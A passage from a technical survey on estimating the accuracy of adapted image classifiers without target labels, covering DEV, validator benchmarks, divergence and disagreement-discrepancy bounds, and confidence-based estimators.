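Before adaptation, covariate shift held, because a single rule labelled both sets correctly. The extractor turned it into concept shift, in which the same features correspond to different labels in the source and the target. An extractor that added 1 to each source point but replaced each target point x with 2 − x would have avoided this. The features would again match exactly, and a single cut-off at 1/2 would be right on both sets. The training objective has the same value for both extractors. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain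 Adaptation* (2020) analyses a similar case, in which either of two coordinates predicts the source labels perfectly but only one predicts the target labels.

Alignment therefore also requires that source and target images with the same features have the same label probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that if this condition holds approximately, a small source error and similar feature distributions guarantee a small target error. Checking the condition requires target labels.

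It cannot hold if the features match exactly and the class frequencies differ. Suppose 50% of the source lesions and 90% of the clinic's lesions are melanomas. With matching features, a classifier labels the same share of lesions as melanoma in both places. If that share is 50%, at least 40% of its answers at the clinic are wrong, and if it is 90%, at least 40% of its answers on the source are wrong. For any share, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues use information theory to derive a general lower bound, which is only about 7 percentage points here, and they acknowledge that it is not always the tightest.

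They also trained DANN to adapt between three collections of digits with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. A developer without target labels would have seen only the rise in source accuracy. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) identifies a related problem with alignment. Discarding information can bring source and target closer together, but it may add an error that nobody can observe.

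### Deep Embedded Validation

The best-known attempt to estimate an adapted model's error is Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), in which You and colleagues used a control variate. They designed DEV to choose between candidate models, such as versions of one adaptation method trained with different settings.

1. Set aside some labelled source images before adaptation as a validation set.
2. Adapt a candidate model, then compute its features for the source training images, the validation images and the target images.
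3. Train a small domain classifier to tell the features of source training images from those of target images, and use it to calculate an importance weight for each validation image.
4. Average weight times loss over the validation images, and apply the control variate.
5. Repeat this for every candidate and choose the one with the lowest estimate.

The main difference from ordinary importance weighting is that the features come from the adapted model. Adaptation has brought the source and target features closer, which should make the weights vary less and the estimate more precise.

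Kaichao You and colleagues tested DEV on VisDA, a dataset with computer-generated pictures of 12 kinds of object as the source and real photographs as the target. They adapted a network with maximum classifier discrepancy, using various learning rates and five values of another setting. On Office-31, which has pictures of office objects taken from Amazon and with two kinds of camera, they used an adversarial method. The table shows the target accuracy of the models that each selection method chose.

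| How the researchers chose the model | VisDA (%) | Office-31 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest source error | 66.4 | 82.6 |
| Importance weights on pre-trained features | 54.7 | 83.7 |
| DEV without the control variate | 70.2 | |
| DEV | 72.4 | 87.8 |
| Lowest target error, using labels | 72.6 | 88.2 |

On VisDA, weights computed from pre-trained features led to a worse choice than no weights. You et al. attribute this to the large gap between source and target in those features, which makes the weights unstable. DEV came within half a point of selection with target labels on both datasets.

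These figures measure how well DEV chooses a model, not how accurately it estimates the model's error. If DEV had underestimated every candidate's error by 20 points, it would have chosen the same models. You et al. did compare estimates with the true error in an artificial regression problem. Both weighting methods gave estimates close to the true error, and DEV's varied less. But in that problem they could calculate the weights exactly and had not changed the features.

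### Why DEV can be biased

Kaichao You and colleagues state that their estimate, DEV, is unbiased. They reuse the derivation for weights on whole images, replacing the images with features. But covariate shift on the images does not guarantee that images with the same features have the same average loss in the source and target data. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, covariate shift holds and every exact weight is 1, so DEV would estimate an error of zero for a model that is always wrong on the target data.

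Suppose the source and the target each contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, and an adapted model is wrong on 3% of the source images of each animal. Suppose also that adaptation has placed the target cats where the source dogs are in feature space, and the target dogs where the source cats are. The source and target features then have the same distribution, so even the best domain classifier can do no better than chance, and every weight is 1. DEV's estimate of the target error is therefore the source error, 3%, when the true target error is 97%.

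A partial mix-up is more plausible and just as hard to detect. If the adaptation maps 10% of the target cats to the features of source dogs and 10% of the target dogs to those of source cats, the feature distributions still match and DEV still estimates the error at 3%. The true error is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 97% = 12.4%.

Kaichao You and colleagues argue that adaptation also helps with overlap, because source and target features can overlap after adaptation even though the images often don't. However, poor overlap is one of the few signs that a weighted estimate is unreliable, and adaptation can remove that sign without improving the estimate. The effective sample size can then equal the size of the whole validation set even if adaptation has given target cats the same features as source dogs.

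The control variate causes a different problem when the weights hardly vary. It subtracts β × (mean weight − 1), and the formula for β divides by the variance of the weights. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the validation images and a slightly miscalibrated domain classifier gives weights that average 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses is 0.1, then β is about 27 and the estimated error is about 280%. If the correlation is −0.1, the estimate is about −260%, and DEV would choose this model over any model with a sensible estimate.

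### Larger tests of label-free selection

Musgrave and colleagues later tested DEV and its competitors on many more models. They call any score that ranks models without target labels a validator, and they used each validator to choose the adaptation method, its settings and when to stop training, across 11 pairs of source and target. On every pair from Office-31, which has 31 classes, the model chosen using DEV had a target accuracy of 3.2%, no better than guessing. They then discarded every model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the unadapted model's. With those models removed, the ones chosen using DEV averaged 67.5% over the 11 pairs, compared with 82.4% for the best models according to the target labels.

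A poor choice of model can also show that a method's estimates were wrong. If a method estimates every model's error rate to within 5 points and chooses the model with the lowest estimate, that model can be at most 10 points worse than the best one. For adaptation from digital camera photographs to Amazon pictures, DEV chose a model with an accuracy of 45.0% when one with 73.9% was available. If the choice was based on estimated error rates, at least one of them was wrong by more than 14 points. Accurate estimates of some other loss could have led to the same choice, because a model can have a lower loss and still make more mistakes.

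The larger follow-up, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim's *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), covers a million saved models from ten adaptation methods. It measures how well each validator's ranking agrees with the ranking by target accuracy, giving more weight to the models at the top. A score of 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table gives averages over 18 source-target pairs from Office-31 and Office-Home, a similar dataset that includes artwork and clip art. Each row shows the best of several versions of a validator.

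| Validator | Agreement with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out source images | 86.7 |
| DEV with rescaled weights | 81.2 |
| Match between predicted classes and clusters of features | 75.9 |
| Confident predictions spread over many classes | 60.6 |
| Confident predictions | 47.0 |
| DEV | 30.1 |
| Closeness of target features to one another | −74.6 |

Plain source accuracy gave the best ranking, and the most elaborate weighting method came near the bottom. The version of DEV with rescaled weights did much better, but the rescaling removes most of what distinguishes DEV. Musgrave and colleagues divide the weights by the largest one and then shift them to average exactly 1. Every weight then lies between 0 and 2, and the control variate no longer changes the estimate. If one weight is far larger than the others, nearly all the rest end up close to 1. The score is then nearly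 the same as the ordinary source loss, which probably explains why it works when source accuracy works.

Ranking models by source accuracy worked poorly on DomainNet126, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, because the unadapted model often came first. For six of the ten adaptation methods, choosing by source accuracy gave a model no better than the unadapted one on any of the 12 source-target pairs. On the older datasets, the chosen model could also be much less accurate than the unadapted one. When adapting from webcam photographs to Amazon pictures, models trained with maximum classifier discrepancy and chosen by source accuracy were 45.4% accurate, compared with 71.5% for the unadapted model.

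Even with the best validator for each adaptation method, the chosen models were on average between 1.7 and 6.3 points less accurate than those chosen with target labels. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers needed target labels to identify the best validator for each method.

DEV's good results on VisDA and Office-31 do not necessarily conflict with the later results. You et al. compared versions of a single method within a fairly narrow range of settings. The later tests included many settings for which training had failed, and a validator has to detect those failures.

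Results are also poor when the target contains only some of the source classes, a problem called partial domain adaptation. Kaichao You and colleagues had reported that DEV works in this setting without modification. With the adaptation method PADA on Office-31, the models DEV chose averaged 93.2% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for models chosen using target labels. *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (Salvador, Fatras and colleagues, 2022) tested PADA and five other methods on Office-Home and VisDA. The table shows average target accuracy on VisDA for adaptation from computer-generated pictures to photographs and the reverse.

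| Adaptation method | Chosen by DEV (%) | Chosen with 100 target labels (%) | Chosen with all target labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| PADA | 43.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| SAFN | 58.6 | 59.1 | 62.6 |
| BA3US | 58.4 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| AR | 67.2 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| JUMBOT | 59.9 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| MPOT | 61.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |

The two methods with the highest accuracy lost about 25 points when DEV chose the models. On Office-Home they lost about 16 points, which left them only about as accurate as the unadapted model. The only combination of method and label-free validator that did reasonably well on both datasets was JUMBOT with soft neighbourhood density, which scores models higher when their target features are close together. That validator came last in the ranking of a million models, so a validator's success with one adaptation method is a poor guide to its success with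 another.

Ericsson and colleagues did not include DEV among their 15 validators. Across 21 pairs and six adaptation methods, the best validators compared the model's predicted classes with clusters in its features. Selecting models this way gave an average accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 65.6% when selecting by source accuracy and 69.9% when selecting with target labels. Validators worked better when computed on target images not used for adaptation, since a model can overfit unlabelled images too.

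The risk was greater in source-free adaptation, where the developer has the trained model but no longer has the source images. On Office-Home, the unadapted model classified 56.5% of target images correctly. Ericsson and colleagues included it among the candidates, so any validator could have selected it over the adapted models. For one adaptation method, the validator that gives higher scores to confident predictions instead selected models with an average accuracy of 4.8%. A model that puts every image in the same class with complete confidence gets the best possible score from such a validator. No validator's rank correlation with target accuracy exceeded 0.11.

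All of these benchmarks used ResNet-50 or smaller networks, so they do not show how often the same failures occur when developers adapt current, much larger models.

### How target labels inflated published results

Most published accuracies for adapted models come from a selection process that users without target labels could not repeat. Musgrave and colleagues (2021) examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of those 35, the code selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels. Six papers named a method that needs no target labels, such as DEV or importance-weighted cross-validation, but the code for five of them used target labels.

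This practice raises the reported accuracy in two ways. Target labels let a developer pick out good models that could not be identified without them, but the developer may also pick a model that scored well by chance. Suppose a researcher trains 100 models that are all 70% accurate and measures each one on the same 500 target images. The standard error of each measurement is about 2 points. The highest score would be around 75% if the models' errors were independent, and closer to 70% if the models made similar mistakes.

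In experiments by Ericsson and colleagues, the unadapted model, chosen by source accuracy, averaged 63.5%. Adaptation appeared to add 6.4 points when the adapted models were chosen using target labels, but only 2.8 points when they were chosen using the best validator.

Weak comparisons exaggerated the benefit further. In papers published in 2021, the largest average improvement over an unadapted model for any pair of source and target in Office-Home was 32.5 points, according to Musgrave and colleagues. When they ran the methods themselves, the largest improvement on any pair was 12.7 points. The largest improvement over DANN fell from 20.3 points to 7.9. Target labels do not explain this reduction, because Musgrave and colleagues still used them to select models. Papers rarely reran the older methods they compared themselves with, and a careful search for settings made those methods more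 accurate. Musgrave and colleagues also trained on 20% fewer images and tested on target images that the adaptation had not used.

The practice has continued. In one experiment, *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chooses its own model without target labels, but the competing methods all report their best accuracy according to those labels. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) describes model selection as an unresolved problem in domain adaptation. It adapts its model using only unlabelled target images but chooses the settings with a separate labelled validation set, and it cites recent work in which researchers labelled 300 target images for the same purpose. A developer who labels target images has some direct evidence of target accuracy, but the chosen model's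 score on those images is likely to be too high because the same images were used to choose it.

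## Error bounds from domain adaptation theory

A developer deciding whether to release a model may need only an upper bound on its target error, provided the bound is valid and not too high. The best-known bound from domain adaptation theory contains a term that nobody can measure without target labels. More recent methods replace that term with an assumption about a second model, trained to disagree with the first on target images.

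### The divergence bound

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For tasks with two classes,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ.

The divergence, which also appears in the impossibility theorems, is twice the largest difference between source and target in how often two available classifiers disagree. The term λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one of these classifiers can reach. The classifier that reaches it is h*, and the model under test is h. The proof has three steps.

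1. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. Its target error is therefore at most its target disagreement with h* plus the target error of h*.
2. By the definition of the divergence, h and h* disagree on the target at most half the divergence more often than on the source.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Their source disagreement is therefore at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

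Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. The proof holds for any kind of shift.

In the melanoma clinic example, suppose the developer can choose only among four classifiers: melanoma if dark, melanoma if light, always melanoma and never melanoma. Dark images make up 60% of the source and 84% of the target, so half the divergence is 24 points. The model's source error is 20%. The four sets of clinic labels from earlier then give these bounds.

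| Labels at the clinic | Target error (%) | λ (%) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 12 | 32 | 76 |
| Covariate shift | 23 | 43 | 87 |
| Every prediction right | 0 | 20 | 64 |
| Every prediction wrong | 100 | 66 | 110 |

The bound holds in every row, but the developer cannot calculate it because λ depends on the clinic's labels. The photographs are the same in all four cases and determine only the first two terms, which add up to 44%. A developer who left out λ would report a limit of 44% even if every prediction were wrong.

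Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case for domain adaptation, since a large λ means no available classifier does well on both source and target. But a small λ is an assumption, and adapting the model can make it false. In the example where the features are perfectly aligned but the model misclassifies every target image, the source error and the divergence are both zero, while λ is 100%.

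The divergence, by contrast, can be computed without labels. If the two collections are the same size, half the divergence equals 2a − 1, where a is the highest accuracy of any domain classifier that assigns to the target either exactly the images on which some two available classifiers disagree or exactly those on which they agree. For the clinic, the best such domain classifier assigns dark images to the target. It is right on 84% of target images and 40% of source images, or 62% overall, so half the divergence is again 24 points.

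### Why the bound is usually uninformative for deep networks

A flexible class of networks nearly always contains two that agree on most source images and disagree on most target images. One can be a domain classifier, and the other can give the same answer for every image. If a network in the class could separate two collections of chest X-rays with 98.5% accuracy, the figure reported earlier for telling four collections apart, half the divergence would be at least 97 points. The bound would then be near or above 100%, even for a model that worked equally well on both collections.

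Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term. With m unlabelled images from each side, it is

4 × √[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and D is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 has a VC dimension of 2,049. With 10,000 images from each side and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 800 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 127 million images from each side.

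The term is large because the bound must hold for every classifier in the class at once, although the developer cares about only one. A smaller class would reduce both this term and the divergence, but it could raise λ because it would contain fewer classifiers that might do well on both the source and target data.

### Proxy risk

In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) use other models' predictions in place of the missing target labels. These "check models" are adapted networks with low source error and similar feature distributions for source and target images. The proxy risk of the model under test is its highest rate of disagreement with any single check model on the target images.

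To calculate it, they first train a check model in the usual adversarial way, then continue training it to disagree with the model under test on target images. During this second stage, a penalty keeps the check model's source error and the difference between its source and target feature distributions low.

By the same reasoning as in the first step of the divergence bound,

target error ≤ proxy risk + target error of the best check model.

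Chuang and colleagues also prove that the proxy risk differs from the true target error by at most the target error of the worst check model. If every check model is wrong on at most 5% of target images, the estimate is within five points. But both results depend on the target error of adapted models, which is no easier to measure than the original model's. Suppose a two-class model is wrong on 30% of target images, and every check model is wrong on the same 20%, all of which the original model also gets wrong. The proxy risk is then only 10%.

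Chuang and colleagues tested the method on 12 source-target pairs of digit datasets and six pairs of office-object datasets from Office-31. They compared it with the divergence bound without λ, restricted to networks with low source error. The table shows the average difference between each estimate and the true target error, in points.

| Models under test | Proxy risk | Divergence bound without λ |
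|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained on source only | 7.3 | 45.0 |
| Objects, trained on source only | 3.4 | 28.1 |
| Digits, adapted | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| Objects, adapted | 2.1 | 11.4 |

The divergence bound was usually far too high, even when its unmeasurable term was left out. Considering only check models tightened the bound for the adapted models.

The results for proxy risk depend on the design of the check models. If too many of the network's layers are used to compute features, it can align the source and target data incorrectly. For one pair of digit collections, adding layers raised the target error of adapted models by 19.8% compared with the best depth. Chuang and colleagues choose the depth without labels by comparing the check models with a second set of check models, which must be accurate on the target data.

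### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, drop the requirement that the second model be good. They define the disagreement discrepancy of two labellings as the share of target images on which they differ minus the share of source images on which they differ. A model's disagreement with the correct labels is its error, so

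target error = source error + discrepancy between the model and the correct labels.

For any model and any shift, the real-world error exactly equals the test error plus the model's discrepancy with the correct labels. For the traffic sign classifier, the 13% real-world error is the 7% test error plus a discrepancy of 6 percentage points. This discrepancy is unknown, so DIS² replaces it with the largest discrepancy that a second model, the critic, can achieve.

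1. Freeze the model under test and use either its features or its class scores, the numbers from which it picks a class, as inputs to the critic.
2. Train a linear critic to give the same answers as the model on source images and different answers on target images. This step uses the model's predictions and needs no correct labels.
3. Repeat the training with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out images.
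4. Add that discrepancy to the measured source error, along with a margin for sampling error.

With n_S source images and n_T target images, the bound is

target error ≤ measured source error + measured critic discrepancy + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the critic's true discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels. For δ = 0.01, the margin is 10.7 points with 1,000 images on each side and 3.4 points with 10,000.

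For the melanoma clinic, with the same four classifiers as possible critics, the best critic disagrees with the model only on dark images. Its discrepancy is 84 − 60 = 24 points, and the bound is 44% plus the margin. This bound is much lower than the divergence bound and is valid under both label shift and covariate shift. It fails if every prediction at the clinic is wrong, because the correct labels then have a discrepancy of 80 points.

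Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption about the critic is equivalent to the bound itself, so it needs independent support. They argue that the critic, unlike the correct labels, is trained to make the model look bad. They also cite evidence that linear classifiers on ordinary network features can do well on shifted images, which suggests that the correct labels are not much more complicated than the critic.

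### How often the bound held and how loose it was

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image datasets, with shifts that included new hospitals, later satellite images, drawings in place of photographs and artificial corruption. The table covers models trained without adversarial adaptation, with δ = 0.01. The last row shows Garg and colleagues' estimator, which uses the model's confidence scores to estimate the true accuracy rather than a bound on it.

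| Method | Average distance from true error (points) | Cases where the true error was no higher than predicted (%) | Average shortfall in the other cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIS², critic on features | 28.1 | 100 | |
| DIS², critic on class scores | 15.0 | 98.9 | 0.1 |
| DIS², class scores, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 75.6 | 7.2 |
| Confidence-based estimate | 6.7 | 30.0 | 8.4 |

A critic that uses class scores has fewer inputs and so fewer ways to disagree, which brings the bound closer to the true value. The bound is still loose partly because some target sets were small, with as few as 68 images.

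For models trained with adversarial adaptation methods such as DANN, the bound from class scores held in only 75.0% of cases, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected. A critic with a large discrepancy is a good domain classifier, because the images on which it disagrees with the model come mostly from the target. Its accuracy as a domain classifier is (1 + discrepancy)/2. Adversarial training removes the differences that a domain classifier could use, so it makes every critic's discrepancy small, whether or not the model becomes more accurate. In the earlier example, where adaptation gave a tenth of the target cats and dogs each other's features, the feature distributions match exactly and every critic has a discrepancy of zero. The bound is 3% plus the margin, but the true error is 12.4%.

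With target labels, a researcher can sometimes confirm afterwards that the critic assumption held. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this on shifts with at least 500 target images, again leaving out adversarial adaptation. They confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of shifts with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on class scores. In the other cases, the data were insufficient to confirm the assumption, but it may still have held.

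### ODD: less disagreement where source and target overlap

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) try to tighten the bound by changing how they train the critic. If an image is equally common in source and target, a critic that disagrees with the model on it raises source and target disagreement equally, so the discrepancy stays the same. Training still pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with the model on such images, and they found that the critic often disagreed more than necessary.

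In the critic's training loss, they multiply the disagreement term for each target image by a domain classifier's estimate of the probability that the image came from the target. This gives less weight to images that could equally well have come from the source, which makes the critic more likely to agree with the model on them.

They tested this on the image datasets from the DIS² study, except for one set of tumour images, and added a text dataset. The table shows results with the sampling margin for δ = 0.01.

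| Training of the model and critic's inputs | Distance from true error, DIS² (points) | Distance, ODD (points) | Bound held, DIS² (%) | Bound held, ODD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adversarial, features | 28.4 | 25.4 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Not adversarial, class scores | 15.3 | 11.9 | 98.9 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial, features | 18.9 | 16.6 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Adversarial, class scores | 8.8 | 7.4 | 75.0 | 73.3 |

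ODD was closer to the truth in every row, but it failed more often. For ordinary models with critics on class scores, it failed in 6.6% of cases, although the formula allows only 1% for sampling error. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

ODD also assumes that, in the region of overlap, the model's errors make up no larger a share of all target images than of all source images. In 4,000 artificial two-dimensional datasets, the difference between the two shares stayed close to zero. But the sign classifier would violate the assumption if light were the only feature. The source and target both contain daylight and night images, so all images count as overlap, and the model is wrong on 13% of target images and 7% of source images. The ODD discrepancy, as formally defined, is then zero, and the bound is 7% plus the margin. The gradual weights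 used in practice avoid the failure here. Night images are four times as common in the target as in the source, so a critic can still raise the discrepancy by disagreeing with the model on them, and the bound is 37% plus the margin.

### Training losses that make the bound too low

The share of images on which two models disagree changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot maximise it directly. DIS² trains the critic on a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes this loss is statistically inconsistent, meaning that minimising it can fail to maximise the discrepancy even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. A critic that falls short of the maximum gives an error bound that is too low.

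A critic maximises the discrepancy by contradicting the model on every image that is more common in the target than in the source. With K classes, the critic that minimises the DIS² loss contradicts the model only on images that are more than (2K − 2)/K times as common in the target as in the source. For ten classes, this threshold is 1.8, and ODD's weights raise it to about 2.5 if the domain classifier is exact.

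For example, suppose that cluttered scenes make up 40% of source images and 60% of target images, and that a ten-class model misclassifies half of the cluttered scenes and 5% of the other images. Its error is 23% on the source and 32% on the target. The best critic disagrees with the model on every cluttered scene, which gives a discrepancy of 20 points and a bound of 43%. But cluttered scenes are only 1.5 times as common in the target, so the critic that minimises the DIS² loss agrees with the model everywhere. The discrepancy is then zero, and the bound is 23% plus the margin.

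Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement part of the loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the model's predicted class. Minimizing this term pushes p towards zero without specifying how the critic should distribute the remaining probability among the other classes. They prove that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes. With two classes, it is equivalent to the old one.

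They then repeated the DIS² experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. For models from adversarial adaptation, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6. When δ was small, the bounds from both losses still failed more often than the formula allows.

### Target images chosen to defeat the bound

Marchant and colleagues also altered target images so that the model made more errors while the critic's predictions still matched the model's. They changed each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255 levels, in 20 steps, and retrained the critic as they went. They altered none, an eighth, a quarter or half of the target images. The new loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three losses in 87.5% of cases when they altered no images, and in every case when they altered half.

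The table gives examples, with all figures in per cent. The labels in Entity-13 are broad categories of object, and the source and target data contain different kinds of object within each category.

| Target | Altered images | True error | Bound, DIS² loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial frost | None | 16.9 | 26.5 | 56.7 |
| | Half | 35.7 | 27.0 | 51.9 |
| Later satellite images | None | 41.5 | 71.2 | 88.3 |
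| | Half | 68.6 | 67.2 | 90.7 |
| Entity-13 | None | 46.5 | 48.4 | 44.2 |
| | Half | 69.7 | 44.9 | 47.0 |
| iWildCam | None | 26.5 | 100 | 100 |
| | Half | 42.6 | 100 | 100 |

The attack was designed against critics trained with the new loss, yet the bounds from the old loss failed more often. Marchant and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from single rows, because they ran each attack only once.

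The new loss made the bounds more reliable partly by making them higher. Even without an attack, the bound was 100% for 7 of the 17 source-target pairs, including iWildCam, where the model was wrong on about a quarter of the images. On Entity-13 the bound was still too low, so a consistent loss does not guarantee that the critic assumption holds.

### When the critic assumption can fail

Apart from sampling error, the assumption holds when the model does equally well on source and target images with the same features and the critic can be any function of those features. The rise in error can then come only from images that are more common in the target, and a critic that disagrees with the model on all of those images has a discrepancy at least as large as that rise. But such an unrestricted critic could often separate source from target almost perfectly, and the bound would then be close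 to 100%. DIS² gives smaller bounds because its critics are linear, but with linear critics the assumption is no longer guaranteed to hold.

Concept shift can break the assumption for any critic. If British and French speed limit signs look the same, a critic cannot disagree with the model in one country without disagreeing with it in the other, so its discrepancy is zero even if the model gets every British sign wrong. The same could happen with X-rays at a hospital whose radiologists apply a diagnosis differently. Mishra and Liu derive a version of the bound that allows source and target to have different labelling rules, but it adds λ back in. They then assume the rules are the same, which sets λ to zero.

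Features that leave out relevant information cause a similar failure. In the earlier example, the two dim turn signs have the same features, so no critic that uses those features can detect a change in the mix of signs.

### A bound compared with a point estimate

Suppose a clinic will accept a model only if its error is below 20%. If DIS² with critics on class scores gives a bound of 17%, the method's record on the benchmarks supports accepting the model. A confidence-based estimate of 17% is much weaker support, because the true error was higher than such estimates in 70% of the benchmark cases. A bound of 45% would not be a reason to reject the model, since the true error could still be well below 20%.

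The 99% confidence level of the DIS² bound accounts only for chance variation in the images the developer collected. It does not account for the possibility that the critic assumption is false, and the only evidence about that is the method's performance on other datasets.

A developer can also make a point estimate more cautious by adding a fixed margin to the estimated error. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this with the confidence-based estimator of Garg and colleagues. They chose the margin using all but one of the datasets, aiming for an estimate at or above the true error in 95% of cases, and tested it on the remaining one. The adjusted estimate met this condition in 94.4% of cases and was 15.0 points from the true error on average, the same as DIS². But when it was too low, it was off by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for DIS². The DIS² figure rests on very few cases because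 DIS² rarely underestimated the error in this test.

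## Estimating accuracy from the model's own outputs

The confidence-based estimate in that comparison is one of several methods that rely almost entirely on the model's own outputs on target images. A classifier gives an image one score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the model's confidence in its answer. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. A developer can calibrate a model on the labelled source images, but needs labelled target images to check its calibration on the target.

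### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimator has two steps.

1. Calibrate the model on held-out source images. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a single number chosen to bring confidence into line with accuracy.
2. Run the model on the target images and report its average confidence as the estimated accuracy.

This works if the calibration still holds on the target data. Suppose the traffic sign classifier, after calibration, has an average confidence of 94% on daylight images and 84% on night images. On the test set the average is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 84 = 93%, which matches its accuracy. In use the average is 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 84 = 90%, three points above its accuracy. The model is one point underconfident by day and nine points overconfident at night, and these errors cancel only with the test set's mix of day and night images.

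Difference of confidences, which Devin Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the measured source accuracy and subtracts the fall in confidence:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

This method allows for a model that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, but it assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does. If the sign classifier's confidence before calibration is 98% by day and 92% at night, its average confidence falls from 97.4% on the test set to 95.6% in use. The estimate is then 93 − 1.8 = 91.2%, which is too high because accuracy fell by six points. If calibration makes average confidence on the test set equal to accuracy there, the two methods give the same estimate.

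A developer can also use the model's confidence for importance weighting. The developer sorts the source images into, say, ten confidence bands, measures the model's accuracy in each, and averages these accuracies, weighting each band by its share of the target images. This is post-stratification with confidence as the attribute. It assumes that the model is equally accurate on source and target images in the same band, which is the stable-loss condition with the model's output as the summary z.

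### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which replaces the average with a count.

1. Give each held-out source image a score. This can be the model's confidence or the negative entropy, Σ p log p, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer classes.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source images scoring below it equals the source error. With 1,000 test images and an error of 7%, it lies just above the 70th lowest score.
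3. Report the share of target images below the threshold as the estimated target error.

The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. On any set of images,

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share wrong but above the threshold − share right but below it.

ATC sets its threshold so that the share of source images below it equals the share the model gets wrong, and assumes that the two shares are also equal on the target. If 5% of the sign classifier's daylight images and 25% of its night images fall below the threshold, ATC gives the correct target error of 13%. If the figures are 6% and 16%, 7% of the test set still falls below the threshold, but only 10% of the images in use do, so ATC underestimates the target error by 3 percentage points.

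Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in one simple setting. A classifier tells two animals apart by a reliable feature, such as shape, and an unreliable one, such as the background each animal usually appears against. Suppose the evidence from shape is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 and always favours the correct animal, while the background adds 0.3 if it matches the animal and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. The classifier is then right on every matched image and wrong on the fifth of mismatched images where the evidence from shape is below 0.3.

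Suppose 10% of the source images have a mismatched background and the source error is 2%. Confidence depends on how far the total evidence is from zero. A threshold at a distance of 0.1 cuts off 2% of the source images, which are the mismatched ones with shape evidence between 0.2 and 0.4. The model gets half of these right, and it gets the same number of images above the threshold wrong. If half of the target images are mismatched, the true error and the share below the threshold both rise to 10%. The estimate stays exact because the shift changes only the sizes of the two groups and leaves the images within each group the same.

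ATC can fail if the animals become harder to recognise. Suppose the evidence from shape in the target lies between 0.1 and 0.35. The classifier is then wrong on 80% of the mismatched images, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold. With half of the images mismatched, ATC estimates an accuracy of 70% when the true figure is 60%, because most of the low-confidence correct answers that used to offset the high-confidence wrong ones have disappeared. In this example, the estimate remains exact as long as the upper limit of the range is at least 0.4, although Garg and colleagues describe any such narrowing as a cause of overestimates.

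### Agreement between models

Another method trains two copies of a model on the same data, with different random initial weights or data order, and estimates error as the share of target images on which they disagree. Yiding Jiang and colleagues showed in 2021 that, averaged over many such copies, disagreement equals error if the copies are calibrated in a suitable sense, so one copy's predictions can then be used in place of the missing labels.

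As with proxy risk, the estimate is too low when the models share their mistakes.

Agreement-on-the-line, which Christina Baek and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how often each pair of models in a collection agrees on the source data and on the target data, which requires no labels. A line fitted to these agreement rates then converts a model's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy. The method assumes that accuracies follow the same line as agreement rates, but it does not require disagreement to equal error. For example, if pairs that agree on 95% of source images agree on 90% of target images, and pairs that agree on 90% agree on 80%, a source accuracy of 93% becomes an estimate of 86%. In practice, the method first rescales the percentages to make the relationship straighter.

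### Regression on synthetic test sets

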